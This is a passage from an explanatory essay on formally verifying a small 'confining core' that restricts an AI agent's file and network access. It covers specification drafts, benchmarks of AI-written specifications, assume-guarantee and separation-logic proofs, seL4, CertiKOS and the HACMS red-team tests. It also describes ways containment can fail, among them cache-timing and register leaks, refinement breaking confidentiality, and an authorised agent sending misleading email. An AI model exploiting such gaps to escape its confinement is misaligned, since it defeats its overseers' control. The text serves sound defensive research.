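- If target is outside the folder, after(f) = before(f) for every file f.

The parts about unchanged files are a *frame condition*, a statement of what must stay the same. *LiveFMBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written specifications, lists an overlooked frame condition among the subtle mistakes that can invalidate a proof. The second draft has a frame condition but is *over-strict*, meaning it forbids behaviour people want. If the disk is full, the gate should keep the old version of the note and report a failure. The draft forbids this because it requires the file to contain the new text in every case.

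The person proving the code will notice that the specification is too strict, because the proof gets stuck where the disk returns an error. They may be tempted to add the precondition "the disk has room for text", which lets the proof succeed. But this makes the specification incomplete, because it no longer guarantees anything when the disk is full, and the gate may then leave half a note behind.

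In the third draft, save returns either "done" or "failed":

- If it returns "done", target is inside the folder, after(target) = text, and after(f) = before(f) for every other file f.
- If it returns "failed", after(f) = before(f) for every file f.
- It returns "failed" only if target is outside the folder or the disk reported an error during the call.

This allows the sensible response to a full disk. It rules out the gate that deletes notes, and the last line rules out the gate that refuses everything. Together with a proof that save always returns, it covers everything except an interruption such as a power cut. Covering interruptions would take a further requirement that after a restart the file contains either the old text or the new one.

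### Checks for a specification that nobody can prove right

The third draft looks right, but as Lahiri notes, only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. There are still several ways to find mistakes.

Testers can check a specification against examples before any code exists. A tester writes down a request and the correct state of the disk before and after it. If the specification rejects this outcome, it is too strict. The tester then makes the outcome wrong, say by emptying the payroll file, and if the specification still accepts it, the specification is too loose. (Researchers call avoiding these two faults soundness and completeness, but Lahiri's meanings for the two words are the reverse of VERINA's.) Yang and colleagues had an average of 756 correct outcomes and 10 wrong ones for each problem. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026)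 notes that rejecting a faulty program's output shows only that the specification excludes at least one wrong result.

Proving that the expected consequences follow from a specification checks it for all inputs at once. The third draft implies that if the same text is saved twice and both calls return "done", the second call leaves the disk as it was after the first. If that proof failed, something would be wrong. Looking for consequences that should not follow is also useful. For example, the second draft implies that a text of any length fits on any disk, which is impossible.

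One way to test a specification is to plant a bug in the finished code and run the verifier again. For example, the bug could make the code compare one folder name too few, as in the faulty may_write. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too loose to exclude that bug.

Another method is to have two people or AI agents write the specification separately and compare the results, as in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), where two agents formalise the same text in Dafny. Comparison is good at exposing ambiguity, but it misses mistakes that both drafts share. Lahiri's example of ambiguity is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader will expect 1, 2, 3, 4 and another 1, 3, 4, with both 2s gone. The TiCoder system looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. In a small study with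 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40 to 84 per cent.

Expert review is the most common check, and recent evidence suggests that it misses many errors. *CLEVER* (2025) is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with a human-written specification in Lean. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports an audit in which three AI agents found arguable errors in 80 of these specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed every finding and accepted them all.

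The main problem in 48 of the 80 was a slip in expressing the idea in Lean. The most common slip was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For save, that would be "target is inside the folder and the file contains the text" instead of "if target is inside the folder, then the file contains the text". No program can satisfy the first version when the target is outside the folder. In 21 cases, the people had misread the description of the problem.

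Attempting the proof exposed only about half of the flawed specifications, and the agent that used Claude proved programs correct against 34 of them. Sosso and colleagues also found that CLEVER's own test could be vacuous. It requires a proof that a new specification is equivalent to the reference, and any two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent. They suggest requiring at least one program that provably satisfies each specification, which would also have exposed the flaw in the second draft for save.

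### How well language models write specifications

In 2025, language models were mediocre at writing specifications. Ye and colleagues gave them 189 programming tasks in Lean, each described in ordinary language. The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of the tasks and a specification that was neither too strict nor too loose for 52.3 per cent. It produced a proof for only 4.9 per cent, so proof was a bigger obstacle than specification at the time.

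A year later, the results depend heavily on how researchers score them. In the CLEVER audit, Sosso and colleagues counted a specification as valid if it was a defensible reading of the description. They gave each agent two or three runs and counted a problem as solved if any run succeeded.

| Agent's model | Valid specification | Proved equivalent to CLEVER's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 41.6% |
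| GPT-5.4 | 93.2% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.0% | 28.6% |

Most of the gap between the columns comes from errors in the references. In another 13 problems, the reference was correct but the description could also be read another way, often for unusual inputs. The high figures depend on the agents' own judgement, although Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work and found its reasoning reliable.

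Yang and colleagues used almost the same problems and report a best result of only 28 per cent, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They worked in Rocq with models from late 2025 or earlier, and 22 per cent of that model's specifications didn't compile. Their scoring also required a model to prove that the specification accepts every correct test case. When they gave the same model expert-written specifications, it proved this for only 30 per cent of them. So 28 per cent is close to the highest score the model could have got, and it is better evidence of how well the model writes proofs than of how well it writes specifications. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) shows a similar pattern for C programs. Models preserved the intended behaviour in 92 per cent of preconditions and postconditions, but only 31.4 per cent of the functions passed verification.

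These are puzzles for single functions. *OSVBench* (2025) is closer to the confining core. It tests whether models can specify system calls, the requests that programs make to an operating system, in a small verified kernel called Hyperkernel. The model is given a description and the C code, which in most of the 245 tasks contains planted bugs, such as a missing bounds check or a wrong privilege check. The best model originally succeeded in 55.1 per cent of tasks. *BODHI* (Chang and Li, 2026) raised this to 96.7 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 and a 519-line guide to specifying this kernel. Chang and Li compiled the guide by studying failures on the benchmark and the reference specifications that would have avoided them. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can write another specification for a kernel that people have already specified, but weaker evidence that it can write one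 for a new kernel.

Planted bugs matter because people usually want to verify code that may be wrong. Suppose a model sees the faulty may_write and writes the postcondition "the result is True exactly when target is longer than folder and all names but the folder's last one match". The proof succeeds, but may_write still exposes /agent/keys/secret.txt.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* with 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of them incorrect. They gave GPT-5.5 and two other models the requirement and the code without saying whether the code was correct. A faithful specification should make the proof fail for an incorrect program, but some of the models' specifications let it succeed because they were too weak to expose the bug or had copied it. Having the model work out the precondition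 and postcondition from the requirement before it saw the code did not fully solve the problem, and neither did other elaborate prompts. Using the specifications to judge whether a program met its requirement also worked less well than having a language model reason about the code in ordinary language. An AI agent that writes both the code and the specification can make the same mistake in both, so a successful proof is weak evidence that its code meets the requirement unless the specification has been checked separately.

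### Is specification now the main limit?

Chang and Li argue that once proof is automatic, writing specifications becomes the bottleneck. In Hyperkernel, a solver already does the proofs, so most of the remaining human work is writing the specification. Lahiri makes the same argument about software in general, since most programs have no formal specification for verification tools to check them against.

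Requirements also change. Brun and colleagues add that users often don't know exactly what they want until they see it. Chang and Li cite a change to seL4 that affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year of work on the specification and proofs.

A proof of safety may not need a full specification, however. The first draft for save describes the gate poorly, but it is a good integrity property. It fits in one line and applies to any program that writes files. If the operator decides that save should keep old versions of each note in the folder, the third draft becomes wrong, because a successful save now changes a second file. The integrity property doesn't need to change. A gate that refuses everything would satisfy it, but this weakness matters less than it seems to, because people will notice such a gate on the first day, whereas they may never notice one that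 exposes /agent/keys. This argument fails where refusing is dangerous, as with the pumps in the waterworks.

The sizes of real specifications support both views, for different targets. In VERINA, the median task has 4 lines of specification for 9 lines of code. The top-level specification in the first seL4 proof, completed in 2009, had about 4,900 lines for 8,700 lines of C. Both have roughly half a line of specification per line of code. At that rate, specifying functional correctness for a conventional stack of tens of millions of lines would take more than ten million lines. Experts overlooked errors in half of CLEVER's short specifications, so they can't be expected to get ten million lines right.

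*OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful figure of about 8,000 lines of structured specification for a complete operating system, from which AI agents wrote the code. The system starts up and passes all 70 functional tests, and when the researchers edited the specification, the agents added a graphical interface. But the system has no machine-checked proof, so it is unclear whether a specification of this length would be precise enough to prove anything important.

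For a confining core of 20,000 lines, the same rate gives about 10,000 lines of functional specification, plus a page or so for integrity. People may not have to trust the 10,000 lines. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay on verifying whole systems, explains why. Suppose an application's proof assumes that reading the 101st element of a 100-element list returns a harmless default value, while the compiler's proof allows any behavior in that case. Each proof is valid on its own, but the system can fail. Trying to join them into one proof about the whole system fails and exposes the disagreement. When such a joint proof succeeds, any remaining mistakes in the specifications between the layers can't affect the final theorem. Only the specification at the top and the description of the hardware at the bottom stay in the trusted base, provided all the proofs are in one proof system.

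This makes AI-written specifications much more useful than the benchmarks would suggest. An agent can draft the long specifications in the middle, and if one of them is wrong in a way that matters to the integrity property, the proof above or below it will fail. People can then spend their time on the page at the top, which has to define what counts as changing a file and list the folders and network addresses the agent may use. The definitions carry over from one installation to the next, but the list does not. If the operator later asks the agent to email its notes to colleagues, somebody has to add a mail server to the list and decide whether the agent may write to anyone outside the company.

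## Dividing the system into modules that can be proved separately

If the operator lets the agent email its notes, the confining core needs modules that control the network. Suppose there are two. The *policy checker* holds the list of approved addresses and the rules for who may write to them and how many messages each user may send a day. The *gateway* opens connections and sends data, but only to addresses that the checker has approved. The proof must show that the pair never sends data to an address not on the list.

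A single proof about both modules would have to cover every combination of checker and gateway states. Researchers have found several ways to avoid this, and each puts conditions on the design.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Write M₁ for the gateway, M₂ for the checker, P for the property and M₁ ∥ M₂ for the two modules running together. Somebody then chooses an assumption A, a simple description of what the gateway needs from the checker. The *assume-guarantee rule* has two premises and a conclusion:

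- M₁ ∥ A satisfies P.
- A allows everything that M₂ can do.
- Therefore M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P.

A suitable A would be "the checker approves an address only if it is on the list". This leaves out users and daily limits, because the property doesn't depend on them. The first premise is then that the gateway, working with any checker that follows A, never sends data to an unlisted address. The second is that the checker refines A, in the sense used earlier. If a programmer changes the daily limits, only the second premise needs a new proof.

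*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that the rule is sound for communicating programs. Suppose the real gateway and checker together sent data to an unlisted address. A allows everything the checker can do, so it allows the checker's part in that run. The gateway could then also send data to an unlisted address when running with A, which the first premise rules out.

The paper also proves that the rule is complete, meaning that whenever the pair satisfies P, a suitable A exists. But the proof takes A to be M₂ itself, which saves no work. The rule is useful only when someone can find an A much simpler than the checker. The first premise fails if A is too weak, such as "the checker answers every request", and the second may fail if A is too strong, such as "the checker never approves more than ten addresses".

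### When two modules rely on each other

So far the gateway relies on the checker and the checker relies on nobody. Suppose a programmer adds a shortcut: the checker also approves any address that the gateway has contacted before. Now each module relies on the other, and it is tempting to reason like this:

- If the checker never approves an unlisted address, the gateway never contacts one.
- If the gateway never contacts an unlisted address, the checker never approves one.
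- Therefore neither of these things ever happens.

*A Logical View of Composition* gives the general form of this argument and warns that it is unsound. In one possible run, a faulty gateway contacts an unlisted address at step 5 without requesting approval. At step 6, the checker finds the address in the gateway's history and approves it. Both statements are true of this run because their "if" parts are false, yet the conclusion is false.

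The loophole is that a module can break its guarantee first and be excused when its neighbour later breaks the assumption. Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* closes it by requiring the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption. The gateway's contract becomes "if the checker has approved only listed addresses up to step n, the gateway contacts only listed addresses up to step n + 1", and the checker's contract has the same form. The faulty gateway violates this contract at step 5, because the checker has not yet done anything wrong. If both modules meet their contracts, the conclusion follows as it did with the loop invariant. At the start, neither module has approved or contacted an unlisted address, and if neither has done so by step n, the contracts ensure that neither does at step n + 1.

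The starting condition matters in practice. If the operator restores the checker's history from an old backup, the history may contain addresses that are no longer on the list. The checker will approve them, so it can't meet its contract.

This use of induction over time goes back to Misra and Chandy in 1981. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) applies a version of it to computer networks, where each router chooses its routes from those its neighbours announce. It makes time an explicit variable in each router's contract, so the routers can be verified in any order.

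Induction works here because the property is that something bad never happens, so any violation has a first step. This isn't true of progress properties, which require that something eventually happens. Suppose the gateway must eventually open a connection if the checker eventually approves the address. The checker must eventually approve the address if the gateway eventually opens a connection, because it uses the connection to test whether the address responds. Both modules can wait forever and still meet these requirements.

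*TaDA Live* (2019), a logic for concurrent programs, handles this by putting obligations in numbered layers. While a module has an unfulfilled obligation, its proof may rely only on other modules' obligations in strictly lower layers. If approving is in layer 1 and connecting is in layer 2, the gateway may wait for the checker, but the checker may not wait for the gateway, so the programmer has to find another way to test the address. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several sound rules for reasoning about modules separately cannot prove some true statements about two modules, typically statements about progress.

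### The frame rule

A more basic problem is that modules that share memory can overwrite each other's data. Suppose the gateway calls clear(buffer) to erase a message it has sent, and the approved list is meant to be stored elsewhere. In a language like C, two pointers can refer to overlapping memory, so clearing the buffer could also erase part of the list. A proof that clear empties the buffer therefore doesn't show that the list is unchanged. The specification for clear would also need a frame condition, like the one for save, listing everything that clear leaves unchanged.

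*Separation logic*, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, makes most of these frame conditions unnecessary. In this logic, {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before code C runs, then C causes no memory errors, and Q holds if C finishes. The expression P ∗ R means that memory divides into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one part and R true of the other. The *frame rule* is:

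If {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R},

provided C doesn't assign a new value to any variable that R mentions. In words, whatever was true of memory that C doesn't use is still true afterwards. The rule is sound because a proof of {P} C {Q} succeeds only if C stays within the memory that P describes, apart from any new memory it requests.

For the gateway, P is "the buffer holds a message", Q is "the buffer is empty" and R is "the list contains these addresses". Somebody proves {P} clear(buffer) {Q} once, without mentioning the list. Anyone who later needs to know that the list stays unchanged can add R to both P and Q, as long as they have shown that the buffer and the list don't overlap. Without this rule, each proof in a system with fifty modules would have to state that the other forty-nine are unchanged, and adding another module would mean revising every proof. Under a related rule,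 if two programs run at the same time but use separate parts of memory, people can prove each one alone and join the results with ∗.

Facebook's analyser Infer, which builds on separation logic, shows how well proving modules separately scales. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), an account of a military research programme on verified vehicles, reports that Infer took four hours to analyse all the code of Facebook's phone apps but less than ten minutes to analyse a single change. However, Infer proves only that the code has no null-pointer errors or resource leaks. Nobody has used it to check functional correctness at that speed.

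### Building in layers

Refinement lets people stack modules as well as put them side by side. CertiKOS, a framework from Yale University for building verified operating-system kernels, relies heavily on this. *CertiKOS* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2016) splits the code and proofs of its kernel, mC2, into more than 30 small layers, each of which adds one feature.

One of the lowest layers provides locks, which stop one processor core from changing data while another is using it. The lock works like the ticket machine at a bakery counter. A core that wants the lock takes the next number and waits until the "now serving" number reaches it. When it has finished, it increases the "now serving" number by one. Gu, Shao and colleagues (2019), in *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels*, build on this as follows:

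- The layer below offers a machine instruction that reads a number and adds one to it in a single step.
- The lock code uses this instruction. A proof shows that the code refines a much simpler description, in which a core acquires the lock in one step.
- All the code above, such as queues and the scheduler, relies on the simple description. Its proofs never mention tickets.

If layer 2 is correct on top of layer 1, and layer 1 on top of layer 0, then the two together are correct on top of layer 0. The team also wrote a second, different kind of lock that meets the same specification. To combine proofs about separate cores, they use a form of the assume-guarantee rule. They prove each core's code correct separately, under an assumption about what the other cores may do, and then show that each core's behaviour satisfies what the others assume.

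The first version of the ticket lock made a core wait while the "now serving" number was less than its own. This version passed every test, but the team found a mistake in it because the proof failed. Ticket numbers are stored in 32 bits, so after about four billion tickets they start again at 0. A core with ticket 0 would then take the lock immediately, even if another core still held it.

The final theorem is a *contextual refinement*, meaning that anything a program can do on the real kernel and machine, it can also do on the top-level description of the kernel. The theorem covers every program, which is important for an agent because nobody knows in advance what code it will write and run. The team also proved that every system call eventually returns.

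The mC2 kernel has 6,500 lines of C and assembly. Its trusted base includes 450 lines that describe the system calls and 943 that describe the hardware. Another 5,249 lines of specification lie between them, but a mistake there can't make the final theorem false. The proof leaves out the boot loader and some drivers. mC2 also has no verified storage system, so somebody would still have to prove the code that stores the agent's notes.

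Fisher and colleagues suggest that operating-system kernels are hard to verify partly because they are not naturally modular. They contrast kernels with CompCert, a verified compiler that works in more than ten passes, each with its own proof. The CertiKOS kernel is some evidence that design can supply much of the missing modularity. Its developers took about two person-years to add concurrency to an earlier kernel, which had itself taken two.

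### Isolation instead of proof

For some properties, people can leave most modules unproved. The seL4 operating-system kernel has an integrity proof, which shows that a program can change only the data that the access policy allows it to change. The proof makes no assumptions about the program, which may be full of bugs or written by an attacker.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes how to separate modules in a quadcopter with two computers. One computer flies the vehicle, and the other, the mission computer, communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. On the mission computer, the seL4 kernel keeps the camera software and a whole Linux system in one compartment and the cryptography in another. Only the cryptography module has a channel to the driver that sends commands to the flight computer. An attacker who takes over Linux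 therefore can't send flight commands unless the cryptography module accepts them. This argument depends on the kernel, the channels between compartments and the small cryptography module, but not on Linux.

The same arrangement would suit the note-tidying agent. Its tools and the Linux system they run on would go into one compartment. Only the gate could reach the disk, and only the gateway could reach the network. Proving that the agent never writes outside its folder would then not require verifying Linux's tens of millions of lines of code. Other properties, such as saving notes accurately, would still require it, because if Linux garbled a note before passing it to the gate, the gate would save the garbled version.

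Somebody also has to connect the compartments correctly. A system of this kind contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and access rights, and one mistake in configuring them could let Linux write directly to the disk. The seL4 team therefore wrote a tool that takes a description of the modules and their connections, generates the detailed configuration, and proves in Isabelle that the configuration matches the description. The proofs were incomplete when Klein and colleagues described this work. The proof about the program that sets up the system covered a precise model of the program, not its code, and the proofs about messages covered only one of several ways for modules to communicate.

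They also say that the method gives diminishing returns when the architecture changes while the system is running, or when the property being proved depends on many modules or very large ones.

### HACMS: a quadcopter and a helicopter

The American defence research agency DARPA tested this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Researchers first developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe what they rebuilt.

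| Part | Quadcopter | Little Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system of the mission computer | seL4, verified | seL4, verified |
| Mission software | Rewritten in the safe language Ivory | Originally 87,000 lines of C++; a portion rewritten in Ivory, with new authentication modules |
| Operating system of the flight computer | eChronos, verified | VxWorks, a commercial product, unverified |
| Flight control software | Rewritten in Ivory | Outer control loop and input/output rewritten in Ivory, the rest kept |
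| Camera software | Unverified, on Linux | Unverified, on Linux |

Most of the rewritten code had no proof of functional correctness. Ivory is a restricted language that prevents memory errors, but a program written in it can still calculate the wrong course. For the quadcopter, the researchers proved that the software has no memory errors, discards every malformed or unauthenticated message, and eventually acts on every valid one. Fisher and colleagues report full proofs for some smaller modules added later, including a *geofence*, a monitor that keeps the vehicle inside a permitted area.

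To combine the modules, the engineers gave each one a contract. A tool called AGREE then checked, level by level, that the contracts of the parts imply the contract of the whole. On Little Bird, for example, they used it to verify that the helicopter does not act on messages from a ground station without sufficient authority. AGREE assumes that the individual programs at the lowest level meet their contracts. Engineers have to establish that in other ways, and Cofer and colleagues mention testing as one of them.

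DARPA also hired a *red team*, a group of professional attackers, and gave it the source code and all the documents. At the start of the programme, the team connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. They compromised Little Bird's software within an hour.

After the first rebuild, the attackers had six weeks to break into the quadcopter by radio and failed. After the second, the researchers gave them full administrator rights in the Linux compartment of both vehicles. They could destroy the camera application, and did so during a quadcopter flight, but couldn't get out of the compartment or disrupt the flight. In early 2017, Little Bird flew with a pilot aboard (two, according to DARPA) while a virus from a USB device and malicious camera software attacked it. The attacks compromised some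 subsystems without affecting safe flight.

This is strong evidence that isolation works outside a laboratory. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers assumed the hardware was correct and excluded physical attacks and radio jamming. The red team's final report describes the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack", and a group of people working for six weeks may miss vulnerabilities that many AI agents would find.

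Cofer and colleagues make another assumption that matters more for AI safety, which is that an authorised user may give the vehicle any command, including one that crashes it. They add that there is no straightforward defence if an attacker takes over such a user's identity. An AI agent with permission to send email is an authorised user, so these methods would not stop it from sending misleading email. The geofence comes closer to restraining such an agent, because it overrides even the vehicle's own flight software.

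### Making the system smaller

Besides dividing a system into modules, engineers can try to make it smaller. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) uses an aircraft accident to argue for designs that are easy to reason about. In 2006 a British Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people aboard died. Leaking fuel had reached a hot, badly insulated pipe next to a fuel tank. The aircraft's long written safety case had drawn attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel and sources of ignition apart. Shankar and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid any feature for which they can't give a short safety argument.

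One way to keep arguments short is to write each part in a small language made for its job. The policy checker's rules could be written in Cedar, Amazon's language for access policies. Cedar grants a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies to it and no "forbid" rule does. The language has no loops, so every decision finishes, and a solver can check claims about all possible requests, such as that no rule lets the agent write to an outside address.

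Amazon's engineers used Lean to prove properties of a model of the Cedar language. Customers run a separate program written in Rust, which the engineers compare with the model on millions of random inputs. In *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Disselkoen and colleagues report that the proofs exposed 4 bugs and the random testing exposed 21 others.

The gateway has to read messages in many formats, and attackers often get in through mistakes in such code. EverParse, from Microsoft Research, takes a description of a format and generates C code to read it, with a proof that the code has no memory errors and accepts exactly the messages that fit the description. Microsoft uses it in the software that carries network traffic between virtual machines in its cloud. Fiat Cryptography, from MIT, similarly generates code for the arithmetic with very large numbers that encryption requires. An engineer supplies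 a prime number and a few other choices, and a generator proved correct in Rocq produces fast code for that prime. Google's Chrome browser uses code from it.

With generators like these, people do the hard proof once and reuse it for every format or prime. But each generator covers only a narrow job, and nobody has a small language for describing an operating system.

In 2006, Alan Kay's Viewpoints Research Institute started the STEPS project, which tried to use small languages to build all the software of personal computing, from the screen down to the hardware, in about 20,000 lines. The team wrote the basic internet protocols in under 200 lines and a graphics system in a few hundred. When the project ended in 2012, the team had a working program for making documents and presentations, but it still ran on top of an older Smalltalk system. The team never joined the short parts into one complete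 system of the planned size, and it did not prove anything about the code. STEPS makes it plausible that much of a conventional stack is unnecessary, but short code can be dense, and no one has shown that 20,000 such lines would be as easy to verify as 20,000 ordinary ones.

In *What You See Is What It Does* (2025), Meng and Jackson try to reduce the connections between modules. They build an application from *concepts*, which are services that don't refer to each other, and *synchronisations*, which are short rules that link them. An email system might have one concept for approving addresses and another for sending messages, with a synchronisation that sends a message when somebody requests it and the address is approved. Meng and Jackson want people and language models to be able to read the code and change one part without breaking others. The design is attractive for verification because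 each concept's contract doesn't mention the others. But the synchronisations determine whether a message can go to an unapproved address, so a proof that none does would have to cover those rules, including any that programmers add later.

The most ambitious plan is Eric Drexler's. In *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, he proposes that AI should replace existing software stacks from the bottom up, starting with the defined operations of the processor and producing proofs along with the code. The new software would not have to copy the old software's bugs, so no one would have to specify those bugs formally. Drexler expects users to accept moderate changes, as they do with any new release.

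People would probably accept a replacement that behaves better, but it can still break existing software, much of which depends on odd details of the systems beneath it. Drexler's plan avoids this only if the new stack also replaces that software or runs it in an isolated compartment, as HACMS did with Linux. Few programs depend on a confining core, so it would be a sensible place to start.

### Where composition breaks

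Even with correct proofs for every module, the whole can lack a property that people expected it to have.

Refinement can break confidentiality. Suppose the description of save allows any error number from 0 to 9 when a save fails. The agent learns nothing from the number, because all ten are always possible. A programmer then writes code that returns the last digit of the payroll file's length. This is a valid refinement, because the description allows any digit, but it reveals part of a secret. Refinement preserves integrity because it only removes possible runs, and integrity is a property of each run separately. Confidentiality depends on how runs compare with each other, so removing some of them can create a difference that the agent can see.

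The remedy is to leave no such choices open in the specification, or to prove a stricter kind of refinement. Klein, Andronick and colleagues warn in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that carrying confidentiality from the specification down to the code needs care. For seL4, the team wrote a version of the specification that fully determines the kernel's behaviour.

Most proofs don't cover leaks caused by timing and shared hardware. The seL4 proofs use a model of the processor without time or caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data). If the agent and the payroll program share a cache, the agent can time its own memory reads and work out which data the payroll program has just used. To prevent this, engineers can give each compartment its own part of the cache and fixed time slots, and clear any hardware state the compartments still share each time the processor switches between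 them. This slows the system and works only if the processor can clear all of that state. Sharing a processor can also make a result arrive too late, which is dangerous in a flight computer. To deal with that, the seL4 team separately calculated the longest time the kernel's operations can take.

Deadlock occurs when modules wait for each other in a circle. For example, the checker locks the list and waits for the log, while the gateway has locked the log and is waiting for the list. Neither violates its postcondition, because neither ever returns. The usual remedy is to number the locks and require every module to take them in ascending order. The layers in *TaDA Live* apply the same idea.

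An order alone doesn't guarantee that each module gets its turn. For the ticket lock, Gu and colleagues also had to assume that the scheduler lets every core run regularly and prove that every core releases the lock within a limited number of steps. They found that a popular operating-systems textbook's code for a related mechanism can let a waiting program go to sleep and never wake up.

Sometimes the interface is as complicated as the code behind it. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can state concisely what it means for an operating-system kernel to be correct. The simplest suitable A in the assume-guarantee rule is then nearly as long as M₂, so dividing the proof saves little. Lamport, who helped develop the rule, went further in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*. He argued that reasoning about components separately is usually of little use, because a direct proof about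 the whole system already divides into parts and the composition rule adds the work of stating what each component assumes. His argument is less persuasive for a core whose modules people will replace one at a time over many years, since after each replacement they would have to repeat the direct proof or at least check which parts still hold.

When an interface is complicated, designers can move the boundary to a place where less information crosses it, or prove a weaker property that needs a simpler assumption. Both options apply to the gateway. Nobody can write a contract for appropriate email, but designers can prove that email goes only to listed addresses by considering the address alone. If the operator needs a stronger guarantee, they can limit the agent to choosing from twenty fixed messages and filling in a date. They can then write a complete contract for what the agent sends,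 but the agent can no longer explain its notes to anyone.

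## Proving the code by hand, and what has been achieved

A contract for the gateway or the policy checker is only a claim until somebody proves that the code meets it. Until recently, people wrote nearly all such proofs themselves, in a proof assistant or with an automated verifier. The best-known proof in a proof assistant covers the seL4 operating-system kernel.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

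seL4 is a *microkernel*. It does only the jobs that need full control of the processor, such as switching between programs, passing messages and controlling access to memory. File systems, network software and drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, depending on the version.

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail in the proof assistant Isabelle. The scheduler, which decides which *thread* runs next, shows how the levels differ. A thread is a sequence of instructions that the processor can pause and resume.

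- The *abstract specification* describes what the kernel may do. The scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle.
- The *executable specification* describes how the kernel does it. Ready threads wait in queues, one for each priority, and the scheduler takes the first thread from the highest-priority queue that isn't empty. The team wrote this version as a program in the language Haskell, so they could run it before anyone wrote the C code.
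- The *C code* does the same with pointers and arrays arranged for speed. A tool translates it into Isabelle and gives every statement a precise meaning.

The proof shows that the C code refines the executable specification, which in turn refines the abstract one. For each of these two steps, the team defined a relation R between states. R(a, c) means that the simpler description in state a and the more detailed one in state c represent the same situation, for example that the same threads are ready. They then proved the following for every kernel operation:

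If R(a, c) holds and the detailed version can go from c to c′, then the simpler version can go from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds.

Suppose threads 4 and 9 are ready and 9 has the higher priority. The code picks 9. The abstract specification allows 4, 9 or idling, so it has a step that matches the code's. If a bug made the code pick thread 6, which is still waiting for a message, the specification would have no matching step and the proof would fail. The starting states also match, so induction extends the result to runs of any length.

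The abstract specification would also allow a kernel that always idles, so anyone who needs to know that urgent threads run first must rely on a more detailed description.

Most of the work went into proving invariants. When the scheduler takes a thread from a queue, it follows a pointer, which is safe only if the thread still exists. So the team had to prove that all operations, even those unrelated to scheduling, keep deleted threads out of the queues. The kernel's design took more work to verify than its C code. In the original proof, the step between the two specifications took about 110,000 lines, and the step down to C took about 55,000.

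The team finished the proof on 29 July 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's keyword for a theorem assumed without a full proof. The community celebrates the date every year, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

### Below the C code and above the specification

A processor runs machine code, not C, so a mistake in the compiler could make the program behave differently from what was proved about the C code. The seL4 developers use the compiler GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and has not been proved correct. The C language is also ambiguous in places, so GCC might interpret a statement differently from the tool that translated the code into Isabelle.

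The team dealt with both problems by checking the compiler's output, a method called *translation validation*. One tool uses a formal model of the processor to translate the machine code into mathematical functions. Other tools then prove, function by function, that these behave the same as the C code in the Isabelle proof. Engineers have to repeat the check each time they compile the kernel, but they don't have to trust GCC.

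Xavier Leroy and colleagues took the other approach with CompCert, a C compiler they began developing in France in the 2000s. They proved the compiler itself correct, once, for every program it will ever compile. Their theorem says that if CompCert produces machine code from a C program, that code does only what the program allows. The theorem holds only if the program does nothing that the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of a list. If may_write did that, the theorem would guarantee nothing about the resulting machine code.

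*Security theorems* sit at the other end of the proof and rule out harm that the specification itself might allow. The integrity theorem starts from a policy that lists which compartments may change which objects:

- If the access rights in the system are within the policy and a program makes a kernel call, the call changes only objects that the policy lets that program change.
- After the call, the access rights are still within the policy.

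The second part ensures that the theorem also applies to the next call. Without it, a program could use one permitted call to give itself new rights and a second to misuse them.

A separate theorem covers *availability*, meaning that one program can't take away resources that belong to another. An ordinary kernel keeps its records in its own memory, which a program can exhaust by making enough requests. In seL4, a program that wants a new thread must give the kernel some of its own memory for these records, so, as Heiser points out, the kernel can't run out of memory. The designers chose an arrangement that makes the theorem true, rather than trying to prove it for a conventional one.

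The team proved these theorems about the specification, and the refinement proofs show that they also hold for the C code. Confidentiality needs extra care because a refinement can break it. It also depends heavily on the processor. A talk listed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) explains that on 64-bit Arm chips, some registers for decimal arithmetic and virtual machines can keep their contents when the kernel switches programs. If the payroll program left a salary in such a register, the agent might read it. Extending the proof to these registers required new techniques.

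### Which versions of seL4 have proofs

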